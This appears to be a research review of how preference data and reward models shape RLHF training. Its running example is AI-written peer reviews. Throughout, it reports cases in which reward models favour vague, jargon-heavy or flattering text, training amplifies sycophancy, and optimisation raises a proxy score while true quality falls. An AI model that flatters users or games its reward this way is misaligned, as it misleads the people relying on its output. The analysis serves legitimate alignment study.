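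Judges can agree more when they are asked narrower questions. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for judging replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, and non-specialist raters then reached substantial agreement. This suggests that experts could set the criteria and leave the rating to non-specialists. However, agreement shows only that raters understood a criterion in the same way. They may agree closely because the criteria leave out the points on which experts differ.

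Experts partly agree about the quality of peer reviews. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) collected 24,638 evaluations of reviews written for NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference. When two people had each scored the same two reviews, they ranked them in opposite orders 28% to 32% of the time, depending on the question and excluding ties, compared with 50% for random scoring. Hiring machine learning researchers to judge reviews would therefore give a usable signal, but a reward model trained on their judgments would learn a compromise among them.

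### When lay readers are the audience

One objection is that general readers' preferences need no correcting, because a novel written for the public should provide what the public enjoys, and a writing teacher's dislike of a cliché is just one more opinion. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their general readers as broadly representative of people who buy books. They also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI ones. General readers don't always prefer AI text, though. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers still preferred human translations.

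This reply is right about taste. A developer would need a good reason to overrule lay readers on whether a story moved them or an explanation was clear, and expertise in craft probably isn't enough. Lay readers' votes are also better evidence than experts' votes of whether a lay reader can follow a text, since experts easily forget what others don't know.

Treating readers' preferences as the measure of quality doesn't work for claims they cannot check. Someone who asks how much of a medicine to take and picks the more confident of two answers was presumably hoping for the correct dose. If that answer is wrong, the vote was a mistake, and the voter would change it on learning the truth. The assertive texts in the 2023 experiment are an example, since the crowdworkers were looking for factual errors and had every reason to report the ones they found.

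The reply is weaker still when general readers barely agree with one another. "What lay readers want" is then an average over people who want different things, and a policy trained on it may suit few of them well. For some texts, the lay public isn't the audience. Authors and editors read peer reviews, so a crowdworker's preference between two reviews deserves little weight, either as taste or as knowledge.

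Many requests call for both experts and intended readers as judges. For a leaflet about a medicine, pharmacists could check the statements and patients could say which version they understood. Someone still has to decide how to weight the two groups' votes, but each group is at least judging something it can assess.

### One question or several

Asking experts for a single overall choice can be quicker and more accurate than asking them to score against a rubric. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to produce legal work at three levels of quality for 30 realistic tasks. Fifty-one practising lawyers scored each text against a rubric written by legal experts on some tasks, and chose the better text in each pair on others. Their choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time and their rubric scores 54.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. A choice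 took a median of 1.92 minutes and a rubric score 4.73 minutes.

The better texts were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker texts to reverse which one in a pair was longer, and collected 300 more judgements. About 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Good legal analysis may need more words, so this isn't necessarily a bias, but the lawyers may also have used length as a shortcut. The test also put the rubrics at some disadvantage, because the prompts varied qualities such as nuance and willingness to take a position, and the rubrics may have measured other things. On about three-quarters of the comparisons between quality levels, both texts got the same score on a given criterion.

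Asking about each quality of a text separately can still reveal differences in readers' preferences that an overall vote hides. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared scientific texts with versions that a language model had edited. They tended to prefer the edited versions, most strongly for clarity and excitement. Readers split on trustworthiness and authenticity, with some clearly favouring the human originals and others the edited versions.

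Judges asked to rate qualities separately can still let one quality affect their rating of another. In the 2023 study, crowdworkers marked texts as less factual when the texts answered the wrong request, even though being off-topic doesn't make a statement false. Goldberg and colleagues found a similar effect with length. They padded ten NeurIPS reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding anything useful, for instance by repeating the summary or pasting in the paper's abstract. Reviewers and senior reviewers who saw the padded versions gave them 4.29 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.73 for the originals. Scores also rose on each of four specific questions, which used a five-point scale. Coverage rose most, by 0.83, and constructive feedback rose by 0.37. Pasting in the abstract would also raise a METEOR score, so that automatic measure can fail in the same way as human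 judges.

The order of the questions also matters. Crowdworkers who had just checked a text for errors gave overall ratings that correlated more strongly with those errors than other people's ratings did. Hosking and colleagues treat this as a bias, and it is one if the aim is to learn what users spontaneously like. But a developer who wants accuracy to count could use the effect deliberately, by asking judges to check the main claims before choosing between the texts.

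For peer reviews, asking judges a few specific questions and then having them choose between the two reviews seems better than using either format alone. The questions could cover whether the main criticism is correct and whether it affects the paper's central claim. The final choice lets judges consider qualities the questions missed. Developers should also show judges pairs of similar length, or at least record the lengths.

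### Time and access to sources

People asked to check facts need enough time to do it. The instructions in the 2023 study told error-checkers to use Wikipedia or Google. They were paid 60 pence for each pair of texts, and median earnings were over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time a crowdworker had to read the request and two responses and check each response for up to ten kinds of error. The scientists who checked reviews of Nature-family papers needed more than three times as long to check a single criticism.

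Giving judges the source isn't enough either. The people who overrated the padded NeurIPS reviews had relevant expertise and had been sent the paper along with the review. They may not have read the paper closely, since the task didn't require it. One way to make judges use a source is to ask them for evidence, such as the sentence in the paper that confirms or refutes the criticism. The judge of the specific review would then have to find the two parameter counts before voting.

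Machine translation has a tested method for slower judging. Professional translators mark each error in a text and grade its severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) describes a version with a penalty of 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a small punctuation error. It cites earlier evidence that this method is more reliable than overall scores from crowdworkers. The two methods differ in both who judges and what they are asked, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) recommends three annotators per text and estimates the cost at roughly a dollar per segment, though this varies a lot.

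Error marks improved further in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) when professional translators went back over them, whether the marks came from the same translator, a colleague or software. Starting from software's marks took no more human work than marking from scratch. The evidence covers only news texts and experienced translators. Still, the approach would suit reviews. One expert could list a review's errors, and another could confirm or strike out each one in much less time than a fresh reading would take.

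Developers who can't do this for every pair could send experts the pairs that differ in their factual claims, where hurried judges do the most harm. Quick votes may be good enough when two texts differ mainly in tone.

### The recipient or a third party

Authors who receive feedback know things that outside judges don't, such as whether a suggested experiment is feasible, whether a criticism rests on a misreading and whether the advice was new, but they also have a stake in the verdict.

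Goldberg and colleagues measured how much authors' stake in the decision affects their ratings of reviews. They compared the scores that authors gave to two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. To limit real differences in quality, they used only pairs in which the reviews were similar in length and had average scores from other evaluators within a point of each other. Across 418 such pairs, authors scored the favourable review 1.4 points higher on the seven-point scale and rated it as better supported and more constructive. The other evaluators, including reviewers from outside the paper's own process, showed no strong tendency to prefer favourable reviews.

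If the preference data came from authors' votes, the specific review would be less likely to be preferred, because it ends by warning that the paper's main claim may fail. Training would then push the policy towards praise, much as it can push a policy towards agreeing with users when judges favour answers that do. Hiding a review's recommendation from the author might reduce the effect but wouldn't remove it, because the author could still infer the recommendation from the criticism.

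Third parties avoid this bias but lack the authors' knowledge. They can judge whether the parameter count is a real confound, but are unlikely to know whether the authors have the computing budget to retrain the baseline with three random seeds.

The authors' knowledge is easier to use if they are asked what they did. After the revision, a developer could ask them which comments led them to change the paper, rather than which review they preferred on the day it arrived. Authors who disliked the comment about the missing control may still have run the experiment. Their answers would need an independent check on accuracy, because authors sometimes satisfy a reviewer by making a change they think is pointless.

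## Fitting the reward model and testing what it learned

Even if every judge picks the review that names the missing control, a reward model fitted to their votes may learn to reward some other feature of that review, because the votes don't include the judges' reasons. Mistakes by the judges add to the problem.

### How a score drifts from the votes

Features that occur together in the training data are hard to separate afterwards. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a preference dataset behind many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. But when they rewrote other answers so that jargon was the main difference, most readers preferred the version with more jargon in only 20.9% of pairs. Answers with technical terms may be better informed on average,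 and the original voters may have chosen them for the information. Some of the gap probably comes from the rewriting, which produced heavier jargon than people usually see ("hemodynamic homeostasis" for healthy blood pressure).

Good qualities that rarely appear in the data have little effect on the fit. Suppose that in 20 of 10,000 pairs of reviews, one review names a missing control, and it always wins. In 6,000 other pairs, one review is more courteous, and it wins 55% of the time. A model that has learned neither pattern gives each review a 50% chance of winning, for a loss of 0.693 per pair. Learning the first pattern perfectly lowers the total loss by at most 20 × 0.693, or about 14. Learning the second lowers it by about 0.005 per pair, or about 30 over the 6,000 pairs. A slight preference for courtesy therefore reduces the loss about twice as much as an unfailing preference for naming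 the missing control. A large model can learn both patterns, but it has only 20 examples from which to work out what the winning reviews in the first group have in common.

Some cues are also much easier to compute than others. Measuring length requires no understanding of the paper, while recognizing why the missing control matters requires inferring that extra parameters could explain the gain. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that score-only models tend to pick up surface patterns like length because they don't reason before scoring.

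Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *LitBench* with stories from a Reddit forum where users write to a prompt and vote on the results. Before they balanced the data, the more popular story was longer in 65% of pairs. A small reward model trained on about a million unbalanced pairs strongly favoured the longer story in most cases. Its accuracy on test pairs balanced for length levelled off at 70%, lower than when the same model was trained on 43,827 cleaner pairs.

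### Changing one feature at a time

Comparing average scores can't reliably reveal such shortcuts in a finished reward model. If long answers score higher, the model may be rewarding their length or the extra facts they contain. A better test changes one feature of an answer, leaves the rest alone and compares the two scores. Language models can make these edits cheaply, but they also make unintended changes.

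Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, used film reviews to show that rewriting a text to change one attribute can change others too. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make those reviews begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. In one case the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so the change of first letter would appear to have raised it by two points.

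Their remedy is to rewrite the text a second time to restore the original attribute. When GPT-4o made the review begin with a vowel again, the typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6. The difference between the two rewritten versions' scores is therefore zero, which is correct. Across all the reviews, the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the single rewrite's estimate moved further from zero as they added more.

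The method assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes are about the same in both directions, and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on the feature under test. Both assumptions are reasonable for typos but less safe for specificity. Making a review vague only removes details, while making it specific again requires adding details, which the rewriter may invent.

Even so, the double rewrite clearly improves on comparing averages. Reber and colleagues used it on several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than they did by comparing averages. They think reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of poor measurement.

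### Where reward models and readers disagreed

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to test five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 requests, rewrote each answer to increase the feature, and then rewrote that version to reduce it. Four open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored the two rewrites. Three people also compared each pair, and their majority vote served as the human choice.

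Vagueness matters most for substance. This pair from the paper answers a question about the benefits of exercise:

An example of a specific sentence is "Regular exercise reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk." A vague one is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being."

The vague answer makes more claims, but a reader learns less from each one. Rewriting the review about the missing control in the same way would reduce it to a remark that the baselines, controls and statistical analysis could all be stronger.

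The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged across the five features. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed on over 50%, about as often as random choices would have. They scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs. They favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs (people did in 33.7%) and the jargon-heavy version in 47.5% (people did in 20.9%).

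Structure was the exception, as the models favoured the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs and people did so about as often. The two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. On sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs because they chose it in different pairs. Language models prompted to act as judges did worse, choosing the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

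On average across the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose a text with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while the reward models were more likely to choose it (+0.36). These correlations measure how often a feature decided the choice, not how many points it added to a reward model's score. When two texts are otherwise equal, a bonus of 0.05 for jargon decides the comparison just as a bonus of 5 would, but the smaller bonus would rarely matter in ordinary pairs, where the answers differ in many ways.

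The human votes in this comparison are less reliable than the headline figure suggests. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three people choosing at random between two texts would average 75% on this measure. The reported rates were 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, though readers could also answer "tie", which lowers the rate somewhat. People leaned towards the shorter answers overall, but the majority vote on any single pair is weak evidence of which text people prefer. Some of the models' apparent errors on these two features are probably due to noise in the votes.

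Agreement on vagueness was much higher, at 85.7%, but the judges were three of the researchers, because the questions were about language-processing research and crowdworkers couldn't have assessed the answers. The researchers knew what the study was about and could presumably recognise the vague versions. The rewriting also changed more than vagueness. In the paper's longer example, the specific answer is continuous prose, while the vague one has eight headings. The same reward models strongly favour structure, so the headings may have raised the vague answer's score. The researchers still chose the specific answer, so the models got that pair wrong, but vagueness may not have been the only cause.

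### Adding counterexamples

If a reward model has learned a false cue, developers can add training pairs in which only the rejected text has the cue. Bharadwaj and colleagues started from pairs in which neither text had the feature, then used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected text to include it and kept the label the same. For reviews, this would mean adding compliments to a weak review that had lost to a specific one, and still labeling it as rejected. The researchers fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. For the structure and jargon features, they also mixed in some ordinary pairs.

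Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Most of the improvement came from two features:

| Feature | Change in disagreement, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
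| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Training on counterexamples worked where the models' preferences had differed most from people's. It did not clearly help with length, and it may have made the models worse on structure and sycophancy, where they had no excess preference to remove. After training against lists, the models favoured structured answers about 10 percentage points less often, although people liked those answers as much as the models originally had. Developers should therefore measure what people want before adding counterexamples.

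Because this recipe adds the feature only to losing texts, the model could learn that compliments are a bad sign rather than that they prove nothing. Adding the same feature to some winning texts would guard against that. Counterexamples can also only remove a misleading cue. If the data contain few correct and important criticisms, teaching the model to ignore compliments won't teach it to recognise such criticisms.

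Training can correct several biases in a single reward model at once. Pooling counterexamples for length, jargon and vagueness reduced the share of pairs in which the vague version scored higher from about 61% to 38.5%. Disagreement on vagueness and jargon fell by 17.9 and 15.1 points, while the RewardBench score dropped by about 0.9%.

These methods all require someone to suspect the right feature first. To avoid this, *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a model to describe which superficial features drive another model's choices. It then writes each suspected feature into rejected texts and fine-tunes on the results, much as before. *DynaCF* (2026) instead strips formatting, padding or tone from the chosen text and checks whether it still wins. Suppose a specific review laid out as a list beats a warm one by 0.4 points, but loses by 0.1 when rewritten as plain prose. The formatting added 0.5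 points and decided the comparison. A test that counts only correct choices would miss this, because the model originally picked the right review.

### Reading a reward model through labelled features

An earlier approach left the texts as they were and used regression to estimate what each feature was worth. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label the replies in a public dataset of 160,800 pairs for 19 features, such as harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence. They then fitted

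score = a constant for the prompt + the sum of (coefficient × feature) + error

where each feature is 1 if the reply has it and 0 if not. A coefficient estimates how many points the feature adds when the other labelled features stay the same. Comparing a small reward model from before and after training on this dataset, they found that the coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09 and the one for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training had moved the score in the intended direction, but good style still earned points of its own.

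After training, the reward model still gave the rejected reply a higher score in 26% of the pairs. The earlier version had agreed with the human choice in some of these, which made up 8% of all pairs. Errors in the human votes may explain some of the failures. GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the human choice on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but on only 34% of those it got wrong both times. The two models could be making the same mistakes, but Revel and colleagues also found many pairs hard to tell apart when they read them.

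Regression can only estimate the effects of features that someone has listed. If nobody labels accuracy, and accurate replies also tend to be eloquent, the coefficient for eloquence includes part of the effect of accuracy. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) avoids a fixed list by splitting a reward model's internal state into many features. GPT-4o then names each feature based on the texts that activate it. It gave one feature that rose with human preference a label about privacy, respect and responsible communication. These labels are guesses, and a feature that responds to good ethical reasoning may look much like one that responds to ethical vocabulary.

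Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, built a reward by hand and tested whether it could stand in for a learned one. For open-ended requests, their formula was

(words ÷ 100) × (share of three-word sequences that are unique) × (similarity between request and text)

For questions with a definite answer, the researchers dropped the length term from the reward and measured similarity to a reference answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on this reward and regularly scored its texts with StarlingRM-34B, a strong learned reward model of the time. The reward and the StarlingRM-34B score rose together, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.97 on two datasets. When the reward was length alone, the correlations were negative.

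For open-ended requests, the formula does not check facts. If the two example reviews are equally relevant and neither repeats itself, the specific one scores higher only because it is longer, at 60 words compared with 35 for the warm one. Adding 60 words of new, on-topic generalities to the specific review would double its score. It is worrying that a policy could raise a learned reward so steadily by following such a rule.

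But the correlations are weaker evidence about the learned reward than they seem, because any two scores that rise throughout a training run have a rank correlation of 1, whatever they measure. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two texts, the formula was right 59.5% of the time and StarlingRM-34B 85.1%, so the learned model had clearly learned much that the formula doesn't capture. StarlingRM-34B is also only a stand-in for human judgement, since its training data came from AI feedback.

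### Conflicting results on creative writing

If score-only models mostly learn surface cues, they should fail when two texts differ only in how good the writing is. Two studies of creative writing seem to disagree on whether they do. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a test on which score-only reward models averaged 52.7%, barely above guessing, while a reasoning reward model reached 81.8%. In the LitBench study, the best score-only model reached 78%, and training a model to write out its reasoning lowered accuracy to 72%.

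The studies differ in almost everything except the subject:

| | WritingPreferenceBench | LitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | AI writing in 51 categories, English and Chinese | Stories by Reddit users |
| Judges | 11 trained annotators with a scoring guide | Reddit voters |
| Test pairs | 1,800 | 2,480 |
| Score-only models | Existing models, used as they were | Trained on 43,827 similar pairs |
| Score-only accuracy | 52.7% on average | 78% at best |
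| Accuracy with written reasoning | 50.3% to 81.8% | 72% |

The gap in the first study is smaller than its headline figures imply. The 52.7% is an average over four score-only models and two languages, while the 81.8% is the best model's result in English. The three reasoning models averaged about 65% over both languages, and one of them scored 56.8% in English, below the best score-only model's 62.6%. Another of the score-only models was built to grade mathematics. Its published English results are identical to those of a general model in all but one genre. This looks like a copying error, although leaving out either model's row would change the average by less than a point.

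Reasoning did not help in general. Ying and colleagues also prompted 14 general-purpose language models to judge the pairs, which averaged 53.9%. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, got 48.1% in English, while Doubao 1.5 Pro, which doesn't reason at length, got 68.7%. So the 81.8% seems to come more from one particular model and its training than from writing out reasons.

Training on similar examples probably explains most of the difference between the studies. Fein and colleagues fitted their score-only models to the same kind of stories and votes that they tested them on, which was not true of any score-only model in the other study. Newer results from Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) in *StoryAlign* support this explanation. They tested reward models on picking the best of four stories, where guessing gets 25%. Two general score-only models from the Skywork family got 31.0% and 32.7%. A model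 with 8 billion parameters got 75.0% after training on about 100,000 pairs of stories, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o.

Training on story data doesn't guarantee a high score. A different 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same pairs reached only 61.4%, and an existing reward model designed for writing quality got 24.0%. Many of the correct answers in this test began as majority votes by four language models, which people then checked, so a high score may partly reflect agreement with language models' judgments. Existing reward models did noticeably worse when a person had written the best story.

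The judges may account for some of the remaining difference. Reddit voters often rewarded a twist or a joke, which a model may learn to recognise from thousands of examples. Votes also depend on who sees a story, and Fein and colleagues could only partly correct for this by requiring the winner of each pair to be the later post. The trained annotators scored originality, style and emotional effect in texts already screened for obvious errors, so those pairs were probably harder to separate. The scoring guide may also have favoured the winning reasoning model, which belongs to the RM-R1 family and writes its own list of requirements before judging.

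The quality of the reasoning also matters. LitBench trained its reasoning models on explanations by GPT-4.1, which picked the more popular story only 70% of the time when it judged the test pairs itself. Imitating those explanations could easily have pulled a model that would otherwise reach 78% down towards 70%. The result is good evidence against copying a mediocre judge's reasons, but weaker evidence against reasoning in general.

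*UniCreative* (2026) defends reasoning models for creative writing partly because they compare two texts side by side, which it argues reduces the bias towards long texts. In LitBench, a model that saw both stories and answered with a single letter did about as well as one that scored each story separately, which offers little support for the side-by-side part of that argument. A fairer test of reasoning would train a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model from the same base on the same expert judgements, and reward the reasoning model for correct verdicts instead of having it copy another model's explanations.

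Accuracy on old pairs is also a poor guide to how well a reward model will judge a policy's new texts. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their best score-only model picked the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. Crowdworkers preferred the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41%. The model had learned something about what readers like, but the margin is small for the best and worst of 64 stories, and training pushes a policy towards whatever scores highest.

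## How optimisation enlarges a small preference

A reward model can reproduce readers' votes exactly and still train a policy that is much more one-sided than the readers. Suppose 60% of the base policy's reviews of a paper contain a serious objection and 40% are gentler. When readers compare one of each, they again pick the gentler review 62% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.5.

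In the exact solution of the training objective, a text with score r gains weight in proportion to e^(k·r), where k, the optimisation pressure, is 1/β. If every review with an objection scores 0 and every gentler one scores 0.5, the share with an objection after training is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 · e^(0.5k))

Each unit increase in k multiplies the odds of a gentle review by 1.65. With k at 1, the share of reviews that raise the objection falls from 60% to about 48%. With k at 4, it falls to about 17%, even though judges prefer the review with the objection in 38% of comparisons.

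### The covariance rule

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved the general rule behind this example. They were interested in sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but the rule holds for any feature g that someone can measure in a text. If w = e^(k·r) is the weight that training gives a text, then for any one request

change in the average of g = Cov(g, w) / (average of w)

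The covariance and the average are both taken over the base policy's texts. The covariance is the average of g·w minus the product of the averages of g and w. It is positive when texts with the feature tend to have larger weights, and the feature becomes more common exactly when it is positive.

For a feature that a text either has or lacks, the rule becomes

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (average of w)

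where p is the share of base texts with the feature, m₁ is the average weight of those texts and m₀ is the average weight of the others. In the example with k at 1, this gives 0.6 × 0.4 × (1 − 1.65) / 1.26, or a fall of about 12 percentage points.

The factor p(1 − p) is small when nearly all the base policy's texts have the feature or nearly all lack it. If 99% of its reviews contained the objection, the same score gap would lower the share only to 98% with k at 1, and to 93% with k at 4. A mild preference against the objection therefore has little effect when k is small and the base policy's reviews nearly always contain it, but the share drops to 40% with k at 10.

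When k is small, the change is roughly k · Cov(g, r), so its direction depends only on which group has the higher average score, not on why. If a reward model gave objections no weight but scored shorter reviews higher, and reviews with objections were longer, training would make objections rarer. The double rewriting described earlier is meant to isolate what a reward model responds to, but a developer also needs the raw association to predict what the policy will do.

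### Best-of-N and rare high scores

Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in the average of g is

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the base policy's texts that score no higher than the text in question. Only the ranking enters this formula. In the example, the selected review contains an objection only if all N candidates do, which happens 0.6^N of the time. That is 13% for four candidates and under 2% for eight. Real scores overlap between the groups, which softens the effect.

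The reviews in a group don't all need to score alike. Under the training objective, the shares come out the same if scores vary within each group, as long as they vary in the same way around each group's average. But if one group has a longer upper tail, the result can reverse. For example, the gentler reviews might all score 0.5, while 1% of the reviews with an objection score 3 and the other 99% score −0.03, for an average of about 0.

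| Optimisation pressure k | Share with an objection, all alike | Share with an objection, 1% scoring 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 48% | 51% |
| 2 | 36% | 73% |
| 4 | 17% | 99.7% |

The weight grows exponentially with the score, so when k is 4, a review that scores 3 counts for about 22,000 times as much as one that scores 0.5. Best-of-N selection can reverse in the same way. The share of selected reviews with an objection would fall to 9% for the best of 16 but rise to 79% for the best of 256, because a larger batch probably contains one of the rare top-scoring reviews.

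This would be a good result if those few reviews were exceptionally perceptive, but a reward model's highest scores may be its least reliable, because its training data contains few votes on texts that rare. The gentle reviews could instead have the long tail, in which case strong training would remove objections even faster than in the simple calculation.

### Which votes create the gap

Optimisation can only enlarge an existing score gap, so the gap must come from the judges' votes or from fitting the reward model to them. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the judges' preferences exactly, the average score gap between gentle reviews and reviews with an objection equals the average log-odds that judges prefer the gentle review.

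Gentle reviews can win most of these comparisons and still score lower on average than reviews that raise objections. Suppose 90% of the gentle reviews win 62% of the time, and the other 10% are so empty that they win only 0.5% of the time. Gentle reviews then win 56% of the comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are slightly negative (−0.09), because the formula gives a very low score to reviews that almost always lose. Weak training would therefore make objections a little more common, but stronger training would soon favour the better gentle reviews.

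Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person judging the answers also wrote the request, since they may believe a mistake it contains. They didn't test this, but it fits the behaviour of the NeurIPS authors who gave higher marks to reviews that recommended accepting their papers.

A preference for agreement can also come from automated rubrics rather than human votes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that GRPO can amplify this preference when the rubrics express courtesy or supportiveness as deference or reduced correction.

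### Tests on reward models and in training

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, with wording such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to correct the mistake. They scored the responses with three open reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

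On most prompts, these reward models favoured correction. The exact figure is uncertain because the two sets of instructions may have produced responses that differ in style. An agreeing response may sound more encouraging or assertive, and the comparison did not control for length. Some of the prompts are also odd. One asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not a factual error.

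In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by whether agreeing responses had scored higher, then applied best-of-N selection to ordinary responses from a different model. As N increased, agreement rose on the prompts where it had scored higher and fell on the others. This was partly to be expected, because the same reward model was used to measure the gap and to select the responses. But the result also shows that a gap measured on responses written to instructions carried over to responses that another model wrote without those instructions. That model also agreed with users more often after it was trained with PPO.

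Reinforcement learning is a harder test because it may not reach the exact solution. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made eight versions of a reward model that raised or lowered the reward for headers and bold type, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They used the covariance between each feature and the change in score to forecast how that feature would change, which required only texts from the current policy and scores from the old and new reward models. They then continued training six copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against each version.

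The forecast was right about the direction of change in all 20 cases where it had the same sign for every copy. It also accounted for 82% of the size of the changes in headers and bold type, list markers and length. These figures exclude two of the eight reward models because many responses grew to the length limit under them. The researchers had set this exclusion rule in advance.

Another forecast used how much deleting a feature from a text shifts its score. It explained only 50% of the change, and almost all of the shortfall was in length, where it explained 7% and the covariance explained 84%. Longer responses tended to have more headers, so increasing the reward for headers also favoured longer responses, even though nobody had changed the reward for length. Similarly, a developer who removed a reward model's direct penalty for objections in reviews could still end up with fewer objections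 if the model penalised a feature that often appears with them.

Training also stopped well short of the exact solution. With the KL penalty that Wang and colleagues used, the theory implies a k of 200, but the changes observed after 200 steps corresponded to values between 41 and 49. When they varied the penalty in longer runs, the change levelled off below the theoretical level. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its size, and the 17% in the example isn't a forecast for a particular training run. All of this evidence comes from one small policy and one family of tasks, mostly with features that are easy to count.

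### A minimal penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any response that agrees with the user's error:

corrected score = r − λ · A

The penalty applies only to requests that contain a false belief, and A is 1 if the response agrees with that belief and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest sufficient value of λ is (1/k) · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative, where m₁ is now the average weight of the agreeing responses. They prove that this penalty gives the policy closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would produce, among all policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the base policy does.

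In the review example, gentle reviews correspond to agreeing responses, and λ is 0.5 for any value of k. Subtracting λ cancels the gap, so the share of reviews with an objection stays at 60%. The penalty leaves preferences within each group unchanged, so training can still favour the clearer of two objections. But it does not raise the share above 60%, so a base policy that missed the flaw in 40% of its reviews would still miss it in 40% after training.

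Setting λ separately for every request would be impractical, so the paper also derives a single value that prevents an increase on average. With this value, results could still get worse for some requests while improving for others.

The scheme depends on a detector that, for reviews, would have to determine whether the paper has a serious flaw and whether the review raises it. Without the first check, the penalty would push the policy to invent objections to sound papers. If the second check were poor, the policy could pass it by mentioning "serious concerns" without naming any. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that any practical detector will be noisy and that optimising against it may exploit its errors. They did not train a policy with the penalty, so its effects on sycophancy and on everything else training is meant to improve remain untested.

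The nearest evidence is an earlier experiment on feedback about poems. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a small classifier (a probe) to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal state, and subtracted its output from the reward. A language model gave feedback on 300 poems after the user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. When the ordinary reward model picked the best of up to 32 responses, the user's opinion influenced the feedback more as the number of candidates grew, but the opinion had less influence with the penalty.

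That result supports the basic idea, but best-of-N never changes the policy, so the policy could not learn to exploit the probe. The two researchers warn that probes can be brittle, and they left the harm to other qualities for later work.

### When the score rises and quality falls

The harm in the objection example can arise even when the reward model is not faulty. The trained policy would please those judges more often than the base policy did, but it would harm authors who needed the objection. Over-optimisation is a different problem, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure stalls or falls.

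Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first measured this carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human votes would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised policies against those smaller models, and scored the results with the large one. As optimisation continued, the large model's score, which they called the gold score, rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

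With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-N: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

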